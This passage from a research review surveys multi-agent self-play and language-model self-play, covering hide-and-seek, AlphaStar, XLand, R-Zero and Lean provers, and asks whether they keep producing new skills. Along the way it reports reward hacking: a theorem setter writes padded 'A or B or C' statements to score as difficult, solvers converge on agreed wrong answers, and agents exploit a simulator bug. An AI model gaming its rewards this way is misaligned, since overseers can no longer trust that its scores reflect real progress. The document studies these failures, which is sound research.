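But learning from real use loses most of the promised acceleration. Although developers can run many copies at once, so that a million users provide a million nights of sleep data in one night, they can't shorten the night or reset a patient who followed bad advice. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world experience takes time, and suggest that this could usefully slow AI self-improvement. For anyone who wants advanced AI sooner, the delay is a serious drawback. These limits also give developers a reason to use simulation for whatever would be slow or dangerous to learn in the real world.

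In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described himself as "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically", although the two usually go together. He liked environments because they let a model act and see the outcome. He distrusted reward functions and doubted that people learn to solve intellectual problems through rewards at all. He expected researchers to find methods that let models learn more from each attempt.

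Karpathy's doubt is close to Turing's point about punishing a pupil who has to guess a poem. A model may work on a problem for an hour and get one score at the end. If the answer happens to be right, that score reinforces the model's wrong turns along with its good steps. Agent societies would make this worse if they used the same method, because a single score for a long simulated life gives very little information about which of its thousands of decisions were good. Karpathy's position therefore doesn't rule out simulated worlds, but it suggests that a better learning method should come before a longer simulation.

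### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues cited the debate-like reasoning of language models as evidence that intelligence is social. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind that claim. The study compared written reasoning on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from conventional chat models built on the same pretrained models. It used another language model to detect signs of conversation in the reasoning. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often these signs appeared in each reasoning model's text than in its counterpart's, after adjusting for length.

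| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and answering them | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting to another perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly interrupted its reasoning with objections that it was considering the wrong molecule. The chat model raised no objections to its own reasoning and gave a wrong answer. Chat models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights all showed little of this self-disagreement, with no visible difference by size.

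A correlation like this could arise just because better reasoners write in a chattier style. Kim and colleagues therefore intervened in a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern of internal activity that tends to accompany expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and altered its strength while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target, for instance (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing it reduced accuracy only to 23.8 per cent.

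The intervention also made the model check its work more often, so the improvement may come more from checking than from anything social. Strengthening other conversational patterns, chosen at random, improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening random non-conversational ones. This is some evidence that conversational patterns help in general, but most of the large gain seems specific to the pattern for surprise and realisation.

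In a further experiment, small models received rewards only for correct answers and formatting. The models began to question themselves and change perspective, although they were not rewarded for dialogue. Models first trained on example conversations then improved faster than models first trained on monologues, especially early on. As with easy-to-hard ordering, the advantage is clearest in learning speed.

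A supporter of social intelligence can reasonably say that argument, which people use to correct each other's errors, re-emerged when models were trained only for accuracy. A sceptic can say that this happened inside one model, so developers can get the benefits of debate without building a society. The results fit both readings. The sceptic can add that the models had already read many human arguments during pretraining and may simply have learned when to imitate them. Researchers could test this by removing dialogue from the pretraining text and checking whether the behaviour still appears.

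Internal debate also lacks much of what supporters want from an agent society. The voices in a model's reasoning share one set of weights and start from the same problem. None of them can bring back knowledge from separate experience, and none can force another to adapt by taking over the best source of food. One model may therefore be able to supply the criticism that a society provides, but the new problems that agents create by changing each other's circumstances would still have to come from somewhere else.

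## Do competing agents keep developing new skills?

Supporters of agent societies expect competing agents to keep setting each other new problems. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2018 to 2021, when researchers trained agents in games and virtual worlds, usually from scratch. The agents developed many skills that the researchers had not asked for, but how long they kept doing so depended mainly on what their world contained and which opponents they faced.

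### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a well-known example of an autocurriculum. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe a simulated play area with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab nearby objects, and lock objects so that only their own team could unlock them.

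Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 40 per cent, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Agents lost points for straying far outside the play area, but they earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

| Stage | New strategy | Games played by then |
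|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock it | about 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp against the shelter and jump in | about 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | about 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | about 380 million |
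| 6 | Hiders lock every spare box before they build | later |

Each strategy created the reason for the next. For example, a seeker has no use for a ramp until someone builds a shelter. Baker and colleagues also tried curiosity as a motive, rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely visited, but this worked less well. These agents moved boxes a lot only when the program counted just the boxes' positions, and much less when it counted everything the agents could observe.

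The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. The two stages that followed depended on a quirk of the simulator, which let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore grab it and ride it, which the researchers call "box surfing". Baker and colleagues describe only the first four stages in a simpler play area with fixed inner walls, and in another version where hiders could also earn points by eating.

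The researchers think agents in the original world would probably not get past six stages. The seekers took some 270 million games to find an answer to ramp defence, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages together. The sequence also needed large-scale training. When the researchers cut the experience used for each update to a quarter of the standard amount, training never succeeded.

Baker and colleagues tested what the agents had learned by retraining them on five new tasks in the same simulator. They compared these agents with others that started from scratch and others that had been rewarded for curiosity.

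| Task | Result after hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Find the right order in which to lock four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as from scratch, but slower |

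The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. The researchers also retrained agents saved at each stage. Agents from the sixth stage did 20 per cent better than agents from the first at locking a box and returning, so their memory or navigation had improved. But on the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as later ones. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to be reused easily. The agents had kept developing new strategies, but these helped them little with other tasks.

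### Why self-play can go in circles

Agents can also keep changing without improving, like the population that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how plain self-play can produce this cycle. If each new version of an agent learns only to beat the one before, the training record looks like steady progress, even though version 4 plays the same move as version 1 and loses to version 2.

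One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, which trains each new version against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. Let r, p and s be the numbers of earlier versions that play rock, paper and scissors, and let n be their total. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average scores against the mixture are:

rock: (s − p)/n  paper: (r − s)/n  scissors: (p − r)/n

The new version plays the move with the highest score. If two moves tie, it plays the one that the previous version didn't play.

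| Earlier versions (r, p, s) | Rock | Paper | Scissors | New version plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | paper |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 | paper |
| 1, 2, 0 | −2/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 1 | −1/4 | 0 | +1/4 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1/5 | +1/5 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 3 | +1/6 | −1/3 | +1/6 | rock |

The versions still take turns, but each gains less than the one before. After n versions, the best available score is always 1/n, so after a hundred versions a new one gains only 0.01 a round. The mixture approaches one third of each move, which no strategy can beat.

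This stops the agents from getting worse, but rock-paper-scissors has no further skills for them to learn. In a richer game, the mixture is more useful because a new version has to find a new strategy and still beat the old versions.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players each build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against its own past versions, did not produce strong agents there. One reason is that the current agent nearly always beats most old versions, so it learns little from those games.

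In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore choose opponents by how hard they are to beat. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x) raised to some power. With a power of 1, three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time get 7, 33 and 60 per cent of the games. For struggling agents, the weight is x(1 − x) instead, which is also the formula for the strength of the training signal from pass-or-fail attempts. The same three opponents then get 21, 58 and 21 per cent of the games.

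The system had three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, that tried to beat every opponent. It also had agents that looked for weaknesses. Three "main exploiters" trained only to beat the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the pool could handle. An exploiter was useful if it exposed a flaw that the main agent then had to fix, even if the exploiter wasn't good in general.

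Over 44 days, this league saved almost 900 versions of its agents as opponents. The best mixture of players at any time consisted mostly of recent ones, so the newer agents had overtaken the older ones instead of returning to earlier strategies. In smaller comparisons, plain self-play also produced highly rated agents, but they were worse at beating their own past versions. The final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players on the game's European server.

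AlphaStar is much weaker evidence that competition can produce new skills, because its agents first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. That alone put them above 84 per cent of human players. During later training, a penalty kept them close to human play, and the main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following a human opening.

Vinyals and colleagues explain that they needed this help because an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse if it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly. To discover a good air strategy by chance, it would have to get thousands of steps right before the new approach helped it win. Competition rewards a new strategy only once it wins, so agents can miss a better one if every path to it begins with losses.

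A league can also fail if its exploiters are too weak. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to repeat AlphaStar's method with less compute. Training the exploiters as much as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per round. With less training, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes a later method that gives exploiters specific goals, which makes them much better at finding weaknesses.

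### Capture the Flag

An earlier DeepMind project did start from scratch, and it gives a better idea of how much a population contributes. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). In the game, two teams of two try to carry each other's flag home, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to base. The agents saw only the screen image and the game's points, and each game used a randomly chosen map.

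The training program matched agents of similar skill and let each agent develop its own rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. From time to time, a weaker agent copied a stronger one's network and rewards, with small random changes. Agents that played only against themselves and were rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a single result at the end of a five-minute game gave them too little guidance.

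Jaderberg and colleagues tested several versions of the system on a simpler task, in which two copies of an agent collected flags on unfamiliar maps without opponents.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with the game's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Population of 30 with the same rewards | 14 |
| Population with rewards that evolve | 23 |
| As above, with a network that works on two time scales | 37 |

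Replacing self-play with a population added five flags. Evolving the agents' rewards, which also depends on comparing agents in a population, added nine more, and a better network added another 14. About half of the full system's advantage on this task therefore came from its network rather than its population.

The agents' behaviour kept changing over 450,000 games as they learned new tactics and largely abandoned some old ones. They learned early to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but later they mostly stopped. Defending their own base became common towards the end. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since an agent that has found a better tactic has no reason to keep a worse one. But counting every behaviour that ever appeared would exaggerate what the final agents could do.

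A team of two trained agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two experienced human players. Two professional games testers then looked for weaknesses. After six hours of practice on one complicated, unchanging map, they could win consistently by studying the agents' favourite routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 per cent of the time. The agents evidently had habits that people could learn to exploit, and playing against each other in a group of 30 had not removed those habits.

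### Why contests narrow at the top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose a general way to tell in advance how much variety a game can supply. They picture all of a game's possible strategies as a shape, with the stronger ones higher up. The width at each height represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in circles, like rock, paper and scissors. For games that people enjoy, they argue, this shape resembles a spinning top. It is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, widest at middling skill, and narrow again near perfect play.

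The method for measuring the width starts with a table of results between many strategies and finds a mixture that none of them can beat on average. The strategies in that mixture form the top layer. The method then removes that layer and repeats the process on the remaining strategies until none are left. Rock, paper and scissors form a single layer of three. In a game where the stronger strategy always wins, each layer contains one strategy.

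Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long circles of strategies exist. Two players could use their early moves as a code to identify their strategies, then play out a result assigned to that pair in advance. If each player can send n bits of information while both a win and a loss are still possible, about 2ⁿ strategies can beat one another in any pattern. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, enough for a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

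Strategies like these are weak and rather absurd, so the proof covers the wide middle of the spinning top but doesn't establish whether it narrows above that. To test this, the researchers created about 1,000 players for each of several games by varying how far a search program looked ahead and adding random variation. They included players that tried to lose. They also analysed the players from AlphaStar's league. All the games that people actually play had roughly the predicted shape. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 recorded games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most circular results at middling ratings.

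Not all contests have this shape. In Blotto, a game theorists use to study how to divide forces between battlefields, the number of strategies a player has to mix keeps growing with skill. The researchers' sample of players may also miss good strategies that a search program would never try.

They then tested how many opponents an agent needs. They began with a small population of weak players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same strategies. Larger ones became stronger before they started cycling, and above a certain size nearly all of them reached the best strategy. This supports the use of leagues, but it also means that in these games, a population large enough to avoid cycling eventually reaches the best available strategy and can't improve further.

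In a game as deep as Go, that end may be very far away. Players can still get stronger at a narrow top, but the strongest players are more alike, so they pose fewer kinds of problem for each other. This fits the view of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues that arms races between two opposed players eventually run out of new strategies. The analysis concerns only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so it doesn't cover societies in which agents have partly shared interests.

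### Changing the world as well as the opponent

Even in hide-and-seek, variety in the world clearly affected how many stages appeared. With random walls, all six appeared, even when Baker and colleagues used one agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, only four appeared with the full range of team sizes and boxes, and only two with one agent per team. In that last case, the hiders sometimes ran about carrying a box as a shield.

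DeepMind took this much further with XLand, a three-dimensional world that generates its own games. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). The program builds goals from simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something, and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". For example, an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or keep an opponent in view. It earns a point for every time step in which its goal is met. Hide-and-seek needs only one relation, with "see the opponent" as one player's goal and "not be seen by the opponent" as the other's.

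The researchers had to keep changing the training tasks in response to each agent's performance, because a fixed set was not enough. They also trained agents in generations, with each new generation first learning from the previous one and then training with the old agents among its opponents and partners. Scores on different tasks weren't comparable, so the researchers adjusted each score for what was achievable on that task and looked at the whole spread of results. An agent that excelled at a few games but failed at the rest would not rate well by this measure.

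The final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including forms of hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag it had never trained on. When it had no ready solution, it often moved objects around until it reached a state that met its goal. With about half an hour of extra training on a new task, it could improve dramatically, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

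This is a much better result for general skill than the hide-and-seek retraining tests produced, though an agent can score some reward while still playing poorly. Every game also used the same controls and physics, three colours and four shapes of object, and two gadgets, one that froze objects and one that briefly removed objects or players. The agent could handle new combinations of these elements, but the experiment couldn't show how it would handle new kinds of element. XLand also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because its games ranged from fully competitive to fully cooperative, and some had only one player.

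### Strategies written as code

More recent work starts with language models already trained on large amounts of text. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025), a language model writes each player's strategy as a computer program. After two programs compete, the model uses the result to write a new one. It can switch to a completely different approach, whereas an agent trained through small changes to a network's weights can get stuck with a mediocre strategy.

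One test was a chase between a fast car that turns slowly and a slower opponent that can turn instantly. Four methods each produced 250 strategies per side, written as programs. The simplest kept improving one program for each side. Another selected only for novelty, and a third, called quality-diversity self-play, combined the two aims. It kept any program that was really new, but a program similar to an existing one replaced it only if it beat it. In the fourth method, a control, the model wrote new programs without information on how the old ones had done.

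The programs used ideas from many parts of computer science, with some pursuers predicting where the opponent would go and others searching through possible future moves. The combined method had the best overall score for variety and quality, and its best pursuer was at least as good as human-designed ones. But the differences between the methods' best players were not statistically significant, and the control also produced a strong pursuer. Dharna and colleagues think this may be because textbooks and public code already contain many ways to control a chase. If so, self-play helped find and adapt known ideas more than it created new ones.

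In the second game, a text-based contest between an attacker and a defender, feedback from play made a much clearer difference, but no attacker combined all the tricks needed to beat the hardest defence. An agent society would need to combine separate discoveries in this way to build on its own history. The experiments also stopped after a set number of programs, so they don't show whether new ideas would have kept coming.

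### Limits that training can't remove

Better training can get these agents past some of the points where they stopped improving. A larger pool of opponents keeps them from cycling through the same strategies, more compute keeps exploiters strong enough to be useful, and human examples or a pretrained model can help agents learn strategies that work only after long practice. Language models that set problems for themselves also plateau.

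The limit set by the world is harder to remove. Once hiders have locked every ramp and box, a better learning algorithm can't give the seekers new tools. XLand postponed this limit by varying the tasks, which suggests that variety in the world matters at least as much as competition for producing flexible agents. But it still built every task from parts that people had chosen.

In all these worlds, agents changed conditions for later agents only through the strategies those agents had to face. Every shelter disappeared when the game ended. The supporters' comparison with early photosynthesis, which changed the air for all later life, requires a world where such changes last and create new kinds of problem. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) outline one possibility in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, with evolving populations, limited resources and rewards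 that depend partly on the success of an agent's relatives. They expect this to produce an arms race of strategies, but so far they have tested the rewards only in simple games where agents choose whether to cooperate.

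## Does self-play keep improving language models?

Hide-and-seek agents could run out of new problems because their world held only a few boxes and ramps. A language model is less confined, since it can write problems in mathematics, programming or anything else it can put into words. Since 2025 researchers have therefore tried a form of self-play in which one copy of a model sets problems and another copy solves them. In principle there is no limit to what the two copies can learn (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*), but the gains have usually stopped, often after three or four rounds.

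### Where the right answers come from

Much of this work started from two 2025 systems, Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues) and R-Zero (Huang and colleagues). Both use reinforcement learning to train the problem-setter as well as the solver, and neither needs problems written by people. In an Absolute Zero task, the setter might write a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. Running the program then gives the correct answer. R-Zero's setter writes mathematics questions. The solver attempts each question several times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct, without any check from outside the model.

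R-Zero rewards the setter for questions that divide the solver. If *s* is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, the reward is

R = min(s, 1 − s) − λ × (share of the batch made up of similar questions)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty for repetition. Suppose ten attempts give the answer 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice. Then s = 0.5, and the first term has its highest possible value, 0.5. If nine attempts agree, it is only 0.1. This resembles choosing tasks that the solver passes half the time, where the training signal is strongest, except that *s* measures agreement and not success.

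In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tracked R-Zero over five rounds. The average score of a model with 4 billion weights on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by round three, then fell to 42.9 by round five. A model with 8 billion weights rose from 49.2 to 54.7 and lost less afterwards, ending at 53.1.

### Different words, same question

The setter's questions seemed to grow more repetitive during these runs, even though its falling penalty for repetition suggested that they were becoming more varied. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare new questions with similar ones from earlier rounds, the share it judged equivalent rose from 71 to 84 per cent.

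R-Zero's penalty has two loopholes. It compares questions only within the current batch, so the setter can reuse a question from an earlier batch without being penalized. It also compares only wording, so it can miss two questions that pose the same problem. For example, one question might ask how many chickens and rabbits there are if they have 20 heads and 56 legs, and another how many motorcycles and cars there are if 20 vehicles have 56 wheels. These questions share few words, but anyone who can solve one can solve the other.

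Li and colleagues addressed both loopholes by storing earlier questions and changing how new ones are compared with them. A language model first turns each question into a short program that would solve it, using neutral variable names in place of details such as chickens and cars. The setter loses reward if that program is too similar to earlier ones. The solver also practises on some old questions. With these changes, the share of repeated questions fell from 59 to 53 per cent, and the smaller model kept improving through all five rounds, reaching 52.6.

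More than half the questions were still repeats, and five rounds is a short test. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six methods, including R-Diverse, for 15 rounds on a model of the same size. They report that all six improved, levelled off and then declined. The memory seems to have delayed the decline without preventing it.

### When agreement replaces truth

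A solver rewarded for agreeing with itself can also learn to give the same wrong answer consistently. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) used an Absolute Zero-style task to study whether stability depends more on the rewards or on a *gate*, a filter on which problems enter training. Their gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

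The solver earned a reward either for matching Python's output or for giving the same answer as many of its 16 attempts. The setter earned more when the solver's answer failed to match either Python's output or the answer the setter had claimed. The model had 4 billion weights and predicted about 14 per cent of outputs correctly before training.

| Setter judged by | Solver judged by | Accuracy with gate | Accuracy without gate |
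|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Python | 71% | 0.2% |
| Python | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
| Its own claim | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Its own claim | Python | – | 0.6% |

Every combination of rewards tested learned well with the gate in place, even the one in which neither reward used the true output, but all of them collapsed when it was removed. The setter filled the training pool with programs whose output could change from one run to the next, so even a reward based on Python was no longer a good measure of correctness. Solvers rewarded for agreement could score more easily by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 training steps, they were agreeing almost completely while getting almost everything wrong.

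Pu and colleagues also found what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. With no gate and a solver judged by agreement, training collapsed faster when the setter was judged by Python than when it relied on its own claims, even though Python made the setter better informed. The better-informed setter produced cleaner, more definite programs, on which the solver's attempts could settle on a shared answer sooner. The solver's reward did not favour the correct answer over any other, so the clearer problems led to a false consensus more quickly.

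To test whether the results were due to Python's quirks, the researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations, where every valid program produces one definite whole number. Without the gate, solvers judged by agreement again collapsed, falling from 53 per cent accuracy to 38 per cent with the better-informed setter and 18 per cent with the other. Solvers judged by the true output neither collapsed nor clearly improved. The language already rules out ambiguous problems, as the gate does in Python, so the finding that no reward works without a gate applies only where problems can be ambiguous. The evidence for the paradox is also limited to the speed of collapse in the Python task, since the solver with the better-informed setter ended with higher accuracy in the tiny language.

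A gate that lets through even a few faulty programs can do damage that doesn't show up in test scores. When 5 per cent of the faulty Python programs got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy was still 65 per cent when 20 per cent of the faulty programs got through, but it was close to zero when 40 per cent did.

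The model stopped learning even with a perfect gate. Progress was fast for about the first 160 steps, then slower until step 440 while the solver reused old problems, and then it stopped. By then fewer than 1 per cent of the setter's proposals were entering the pool, mainly because so few matched the solver's level. Loosening the gate didn't help. Filtering had prevented a collapse, but the plateau had a different cause.

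### Hard problems that teach little

Bailey and colleagues ruled out false consensus by using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They tried to solve as many as possible of 3,323 problems ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics, having already removed problems that other provers solved easily and ones that appeared to be false. Their model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, had 7 billion weights and had already trained extensively on Lean.

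In each round, the solver attempts every target problem eight times. For each target it has never solved, the setter writes a simpler, related theorem, and the solver attempts that eight times too. A third copy of the model, the Guide, grades the new theorem. The setter's reward is

R = R_solve × R_guide

The first factor is 1 − s, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeeded. It drops to zero if every attempt failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30 per cent of that round. The second factor comes from the Guide's marks:

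R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0.

For example, if the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, and the theorem has relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy, the reward is 0.75 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 4.5. An equally difficult theorem with a convoluted conclusion receives no reward.

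When the researchers removed the Guide, the setter was rewarded only for difficulty. It produced far more theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved fewer of the target problems. Eventually more than 80 per cent of the setter's theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10 per cent of the targets, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Proving such a statement requires proving only one of its parts, so much of the difficulty probably came from sorting through the irrelevant ones. This is reward hacking by the setter, and Lean could not prevent it because a pointless theorem can have a valid proof. With the Guide in place, the theorems stayed about as short and simple as the targets.

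To estimate where each method would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted this curve to the share of target problems solved so far:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the number of attempts generated, R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the value of C at which the curve is halfway up, and B controls how quickly the curve rises. The fitted ceiling for the full method was 67.1 per cent, or about 2,230 problems, which is 7 per cent higher than for the best version of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems.

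The Guide accounts for only a small part of that difference. Without it, the fitted ceiling was 65.5 per cent, and that estimate varied by about 1.1 per cent depending on which data points were fitted. Better evidence that the Guide helped is that the version with it was ahead throughout the run. Aiming each theorem at a particular unsolved problem mattered more. A setter with neither a target nor a Guide wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

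Bailey and colleagues also tried a setter that never learned, as Google DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof has done. This avoided the drift, but the setter ran short of useful theorems as the solver learned to prove everything in the setter's range. With one common training algorithm, the solver's attempts became so alike that it proved a given theorem either every time or never, which left a trainable setter with no reward to learn from.

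After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the target problems than a version with 671 billion weights did at *pass@4*, which counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. This is impressive for a model about a hundredth of the size, but the large model made only about 13,300 attempts in total and did no extra training on these problems. The comparison shows that long self-play can make up for size on a fixed list of problems. It doesn't show that the small model got better at proving new theorems, because the researchers measured progress on that same list.

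The method also relied on more human input than its name suggests. During a long trial run, the researchers read the setter's theorems and noted their faults, then wrote the Guide's marking scheme to penalize them. The Guide does not learn during training, and the researchers expect the hardest problems to require one that does.

### Whether larger models last longer

If plateaus come from the limited ability of small models, larger models should improve for more rounds. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they do. Its setter writes a user's request, a menu of software tools and the correct instruction to a tool, which the solver has to reproduce. Over five rounds, the smaller models generally peaked around the third, while the largest, with 3 billion weights, was still improving at the end.

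That model may just have been learning more slowly. In the standard three rounds it gained only 4.5 points, compared with 23 for a model half its size. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) found no such delay when models trained repeatedly on answers they had labelled themselves. By round three, a model with 1.5 billion weights had improved from 37.1 to 40.3 on mathematics, and one with 7 billion from 45.3 to 50.6. The larger model had gained more, but further rounds gave both models little or no improvement, or made them worse.

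The training experiments in these studies all used models with at most 14 billion weights, and most used models with 7 billion or fewer. These experiments can show how self-play fails, but not how many rounds it would take for a leading model to stop improving.

Some methods that researchers call self-play have a ceiling built in. There is no setter in these methods, and the model learns to tell expert answers from its own earlier ones and to write more like the expert. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse them as imitation. For one well-known method, they prove that under idealised conditions the distance D between the model's answers and the expert's satisfies

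D after k rounds ≤ (1 − 1/β)^k × D at the start

where β, which must be at least 1, limits how far the model moves in each round. With β = 2, at most an eighth of the distance remains after three rounds. The gains therefore have to shrink, and a perfect imitator has nothing left to learn. In their own test of a related method, a model with 4 billion weights stopped improving after the third of six rounds. This ceiling doesn't carry over directly to a setter and solver, because a setter can keep changing the problems.

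### A limit in principle or an engineering fault

Wang and colleagues believe that a closed loop eventually runs out of information. To measure this, they trained a small separate model on the problems and answers from one round, then compared how badly it predicted the next round's text with how badly it predicted the old text:

gain = average loss on the new round − average loss on the previous round

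The loss is the same kind of measure used in pretraining. When the gain is near zero, the new round contains few patterns that the previous one lacked. In a run of R-Zero, the gain reached zero in round three, and accuracy peaked one round later at 43.0 per cent. The model was mostly practising what it could already do, and by round 15 accuracy had fallen to 28.9 per cent and the average number of different correct solutions per problem had dropped from 2.6 to 1.4.

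This explanation fits R-Zero, where no outside source corrects the solver. A majority vote can make a model more consistent on questions it usually gets right, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the attempts share. Such systems therefore plausibly have some limit in principle. The argument is weaker when Python or Lean checks the answers, because each check can give the model information it didn't reliably have. AlphaZero reached its level of play with only the rules of the game to correct it.

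The declines look much more like engineering faults than the plateaus do, and some may have little to do with self-play. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models on a fixed collection of programming problems without a setter. In one run, the score of a model with 7 billion weights rose from 25 to 81 per cent within 50 training steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. Shorter, repeated runs showed the same rise and fall at two model sizes. Continuing the same training can evidently destroy a skill it has just produced. Keeping the best version and stopping sooner raised the final score from 11.8 to 22.2 per cent, though each figure comes from only a few runs.

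Plateaus are harder to classify. In Lean, a better setter raised the level at which progress stalled, which suggests that at least part of the earlier plateau came from a design flaw. But no one has yet shown a setter and solver that improve indefinitely. The fitted curve can't establish whether self-play has a limit, because its formula assumes that progress levels off and some of the unsolved problems may be impossible to prove.

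Developers can also add outside material instead of relying on self-play alone. After their loop had stopped, Wang and colleagues added problems resembling those the model got wrong, and its mathematics average rose by another 2.1 points. Yu and colleagues found that outside examples can also make the questions a model writes more varied. On a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of question a model produces, the most varied model they tested scored 12.0 without examples and 29.1 with prompts that drew on an existing dataset. If these results hold more generally, self-play is better for getting more out of human-written problems than for replacing them.

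A survey by Yu and colleagues found that most self-play studies use subjects in which a program can check the answer, and that few deal with open-ended work such as creative writing. They also tested nine models as judges of such work, using 150 examples designed to mislead them with length, formatting or a confident tone. Without detailed criteria, no judge chose the better answer more than 54 per cent of the time on average. With criteria, the best judge reached 84 per cent, which still leaves many errors for a solver to exploit over a long training run.

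## Do skills learned in games carry over to other work?

A game's rules give self-play a reliable outside check, but a model that can only win games is of little use. Games and simulated societies lead towards advanced AI only if the skills learned in them carry over to other work. The skills that OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned hardly carried over. Language models might do better because they reason in words, and a habit such as working through cases one at a time could help with a proof as well as a card game.

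### Three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature form of poker) and a simple negotiation over resources. One model played both sides, and its prompt specified which side it was on. The only reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game.

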